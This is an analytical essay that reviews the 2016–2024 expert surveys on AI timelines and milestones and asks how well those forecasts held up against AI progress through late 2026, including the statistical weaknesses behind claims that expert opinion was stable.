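These verdicts date from February 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since, so "not met" is a poor guide to what AI can do in December 2026, especially in mathematics. The clear success is writing Python code, which AI managed at least five years before the date by which the 2019 respondents gave it a 50% chance, and at least eight years before the equivalent date in the 2016 survey.

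More recent evidence on the Top 40 song comes from "Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, which had reached number 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart, by early August 2026. According to Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated...* (2026), another producer showed how easily the music generator Treblo could reproduce the song's vocal style. Treblo's own detection tool rated the song "very likely Treblo". A few days later, Catlin's *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer...* (2026) reported that the artist had admitted using AI after months of denials.

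At number 58, "Rubberz" was 18 places short of the Top 40. The milestone also requires the system to output the complete song as an audio file, so an artist's admission of using AI is not quite enough. heise online's *Walk My Walk* reported that an AI-generated song of that name by Breaking Rust reached number one, but on a chart of digital sales of country songs. Still, the 2019 respondents gave AI only a 25% chance of producing a Top 40 song by late 2026 and a 50% chance by 2031, and "Rubberz" came close enough to suggest that the 2031 date was rather late.

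It also shows how hard it can be to tell when a milestone has been reached. If an artist or novelist hid their use of AI, a hit song or bestseller could go uncounted. The 2019 wording required the achievement to be public.

Other milestones were probably feasible but untested. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues thought AI might already be able to write a good history essay or read aloud like a voice actor, but they knew of nobody who had tested recent models against the milestones' exact wording.

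The Angry Birds forecasts are harder to judge. The authors noted that academic teams with relatively little computing power had won the AI competition in most years, so a large lab might have succeeded if it had tried. But the competition's organisers suspected that the task was not yet feasible, because deep learning was badly suited to it. Only the 2016 question allowed for a lack of interest from labs, so the same facts could count as a success for one forecast and a failure for the other.

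The hacking milestone might never be tested as written. It requires a fully autonomous system to beat the best human team in the DEF CON final while that team makes no substantial use of AI tools, and the best teams may all adopt such tools. The milestone for finding a software vulnerability is much easier to judge, since it only requires a machine learning system to find one serious flaw in widely used software, mainly by reading the code.

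For the driving task, the vehicle must be safer and more efficient than the median human "across a wide range of driving conditions". A driverless taxi fleet could have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still not meet this standard if it had to stay off motorways or could not handle roadworks. The evidence would have to cover both the places where the cars operate and those where they do not.

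Despite its short name, the theorem milestone requires a system both to come up with theorems and to prove them "routinely and autonomously", at a standard worthy of today's top journals. AI proofs of several famous conjectures would show that a machine can do the proving, perhaps better than any human. They would not meet the whole milestone, because people had already stated the conjectures and recognised that they mattered. A system that regularly chose its own questions and produced answers worthy of those journals would meet it, even if none of the results was famous.

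## Does the agreement between the surveys show that expert opinion was stable?

Zhang and colleagues wrote that the lack of a difference between the 2016 and 2019 dates for HLMI "shows stability in forecasts" over time. They confined this claim to a subset of the researchers who published at two conferences, and they did not claim that the forecasts were accurate. They warned that leading experts do not necessarily make the best forecasts. They valued the results because they show what the researchers building AI believe about its future, which may affect what those researchers choose to work on.

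The paper is not entirely consistent about this modest position. Its conclusion extends the stability claim to nearer-term milestones, although the same paragraph reports a "substantial movement towards the present" in those forecasts. The authors also knew of 19 surveys on HLMI timelines, going back to 1972, and thought that forecasts had moved later since 2016. The case for stability therefore rests mainly on two dates, 2058 and 2060.

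### The same date for an easier target

The new respondents in 2019 were forecasting an easier milestone than the 2016 respondents, since human-level machines don't have to do every task or be cheaper than people. If researchers' views had stayed the same, the predicted date should have moved earlier, but it moved later by two years.

One explanation for the agreement is that researchers had become more sceptical, but the easier definition hid the change. The panel gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. In 2016, when everyone forecast high-level machine intelligence, the future panel members' 50% date was 4 years later than the whole sample's. In 2019 their date was 16 years later than that of the new respondents, who had the easier definition. If the definition accounts for the extra 12 years, the new respondents would have put high-level machine intelligence at about 2072, which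 would mean timelines had lengthened by more than a decade. But the panel had only 49 members, so the 12 years could easily be noise.

Another explanation is that respondents paid little attention to the definition and answered a vaguer question, such as "when will AI be as good as people?" If so, their beliefs may well have been stable, but it is hard to say what they were about.

Two groups can give the same date for advanced AI and still disagree about how soon AI will replace human labour. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that a group of superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-range questions) in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060, the same date as in the 2019 survey. But their target was a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields,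 solve interview-level coding problems and quickly learn one difficult Atari game. When the organisers later asked about AI that could cheaply and fully substitute for human labour, or transform the economy as much, the superforecasters gave it only a 13% chance by 2070. They were probably far more sceptical than the machine learning researchers, despite the matching 2060 dates.

In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts similarly objected that Zhang and colleagues had reworded many questions in the 2019 survey, including the definition of HLMI, so much of their data was "not directly comparable" with the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It considered this especially serious because small changes in framing had already produced large changes in forecasts.

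Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers with their own aggregation method, which addresses the difference in method but not the difference in definition. They also kept the old definition for the panel, the people who answered the same question twice. The panel comparison addresses both differences, but it gives little support for stability, because the panel's date moved from 2062 to 2076.

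### What the tests can and can't rule out

Neither the two-year shift between the main samples nor the 14-year shift in the panel was statistically significant, but the data may still be compatible with a large change in opinion, particularly in the panel. Since a 14-year shift among the panel's 49 people was not significant, a real shift of 5 or 10 years would probably have gone undetected too.

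Showing that opinion was stable would have required an equivalence test, which means deciding in advance how big a change would matter, say ten years, and then checking whether the data ruled out a change that big. The abstract attributes the panel's non-significant result to the small sample, which is sensible, but the conclusion then lists the same result in support of stability, which seems inconsistent.

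The surveys were also too close together to show whether researchers had a fixed date in mind or always thought of human-level machines as about 42 years away. The forecast would have stayed at 2058 in the first case and moved to 2061 by the 2019 survey in the second. The actual forecast was 2060. The difference matters because a fixed date can be checked when it arrives, while researchers who always expect the same wait could repeat their answer for decades without being proved wrong.

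### Do the individual forecasts fit together?

A group average can stay the same even if individual respondents' answers are inconsistent. As one check on consistency, Zhang and colleagues tested whether people who expected human-level machine intelligence early also expected the milestones early. They used the logarithm of each person's 50% date for human-level machine intelligence to predict the logarithm of their 50% dates for milestones, allowing for some milestones being harder than others. They found no significant relationship (p = 0.695 in one version of the model and 0.785 in another).

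This is surprising because phone banking, translation and programming are all paid work. Someone who thinks machines are decades away from doing such work well should presumably also think they are decades away from doing more than 90% of paid tasks well.

But it doesn't prove that respondents were confused. Someone could consistently expect an AI bestseller soon and human-level machine intelligence much later, because the latter also requires a lot of physical work. The correlation was not significant, but the test could have missed a real relationship because each person forecast only three milestones and the fitted 50% dates were noisy.

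The result matters more for using the forecasts. Zhang and colleagues hoped to learn, as milestones were reached, whether the people who had forecast them well had distinctive views about HLMI. If the two kinds of forecast are unrelated, a good record on milestones is little help in choosing whose long-range forecast to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* similarly found that, in another survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on short-term questions as people who expected it later.

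The 2016 forecasts contain stronger evidence of inconsistency. Respondents expected machines that could do every *job* ("full automation of labor") 77 years later than machines that could do every *task*. Each person answered only one of the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But the organisers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

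Grace and colleagues found gaps of more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and said they did not know why. They suggested several possibilities:

- Only the people forecasting HLMI had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- The people forecasting full automation had first considered several specific occupations, which may have made them think harder about the obstacles.
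- Some may have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to.

None of these seems enough to explain sixty years, but they could add up.

The HLMI date also reflects only one of the two questions the researchers answered. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the 2023 answers to both questions and got a 50% date of 2073, 26 years later than the HLMI date alone. Adamczewski also stressed that fitting curves to the answers and combining them involves many judgement calls.

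### The later surveys

AI Impacts has now run its survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost identical questions. For the first three of these, and for 2019, the 50% dates were:

| Survey | People who replied | Definition of HLMI | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | High-level | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2019 | 524 | Human-level | 2060 | Not asked |
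| 2022 | 738 | High-level | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | High-level | 2047 | 2116 |

(The AI Impacts dates come from averaging individual curves, which is why the 2016 date is 2061 and not 2058.)

The 2022 survey is better evidence of stability than the 2019 survey. AI Impacts again surveyed researchers who had published at ICML and NeurIPS, and it used the same definition and method of combining answers as in 2016. The forecast date moved by only two years, from 2061 to 2059. This result also counts against the idea that researchers always predict the same wait, because the wait fell from 45 years to 37. A constant wait of 45 years would have moved the date to 2067.

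However, the forecasts were not stable on every question. The predicted date for full automation of labor moved roughly 26 years later over the same period. The shift probably reflects the difficulty of measuring researchers' views more than a change in those views, since a date well over a century away depends heavily on the fitted curve.

Researchers also became less optimistic about the consequences. The median probability that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely good" was 20% in 2016 and 2019, but 10% in 2022. On the same −2 to 2 scale, the average probabilities that AI Impacts published give an expected value of about 0.3 in 2022, compared with 0.52 in 2016 and about 0.6 in 2019. So researchers expected HLMI at about the same time as before but thought it would be considerably less beneficial. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*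 (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That survey asked a different question, but the result fits the same trend.

The agreement on dates ended in 2023. In October of that year, Grace and colleagues found a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 result, which they give as 2060. The date for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved less. It was 2027, compared with 2025 in the 2016 survey.

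Part of the change could be due to who answered. The 2023 team wrote to about 20,000 authors from six publication venues instead of two, and 15% replied, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods. But progress in AI seems likely to be the main reason. The 2022 survey closed in early August, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. According to an Effective Altruism Forum post that Piper co-drafted, progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised machine learning researchers and superforecasters.

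Zhang and colleagues had hoped that forecasts might change before major advances and so help people predict them. But a few months before ChatGPT's release, the surveyed researchers gave nearly the same date as they had previously, and afterwards they gave a much earlier one. Their forecasts seem to have changed only in response to the advance.

### Has anyone followed the same people for longer?

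The 2022 and 2023 samples were mostly new people, so they can't show how many individuals changed their minds. Zhang and colleagues had called for larger panels spanning more than three years, and AI Impacts tried to build one in 2022. It contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave them the questions they had answered before, including some from the 2019 questionnaire. That design could separate changes of opinion from changes of definition, but AI Impacts' account of the survey gives no results from this matched panel.

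The nearest substitute is a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament. The institute surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel should eventually show how individuals respond to progress in AI, and date those responses far more precisely than surveys several years apart can. It cannot show whether the 2019 respondents changed their views, because it began years later, with different people and different questions.

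Its results are also hard to convert into a date for HLMI. One question described a scenario of rapid progress and asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that it had best matched events. The average expert's answer was 23%. The institute's report at first wrongly presented this share as the probability of rapid progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the wording was corrected after readers objected.

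### Experts can agree and be wrong

Even perfect agreement between surveys would not show that the forecasts were right. Researchers read the same papers and see the same systems, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, says in the AI Impacts FAQ that people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates. Grace defends collecting them because policymakers have to act on guesses about the future anyway, and are better off with guesses from many fairly well-informed people.

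In 2023, Scott Alexander concluded in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* that the researchers' milestone forecasts from 2016 had been "just right" overall, even though ChatGPT had surprised many people.

By late 2026 their forecasts looked too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts had underestimated progress, though by less than superforecasters and the general public had. AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

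The most striking case comes from mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each, was about 2054. The respondents had published at top AI conferences, much like the people who gave the 2060 date. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026.

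Other forecasts were wrong by less. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person about three hours, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. But most people correctly expected that AI would have had little effect on GDP or employment by now.

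Todd's scoring is informal, and Todd was one of the forecasters and made some large errors. A forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult maths problems, by the end of 2026 was higher than most, but AI had reached 94% by September. Epoch AI also found less one-sided errors for 2025. The median forecasts were close for most benchmarks, and the main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills. But the errors in Todd's comparison are mostly in the same direction, and some are very large.

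The averages also hid a lot of disagreement among experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. The median alone would not show that some of these experts were much less surprised than others by what happened the next year.

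None of this shows whether 2060 was a good forecast. The 2019 respondents gave human-level machine intelligence only a 5% chance of arriving by 2030, so they expected that it would not exist in December 2026. Someone who gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 would probably have expected the same. Its arrival in the next few years would be strong evidence against their forecast, but confirming it would require comparing machines with the median paid worker of 2019 on the tasks in O\*NET, which range from writing reports to repairing roofs.
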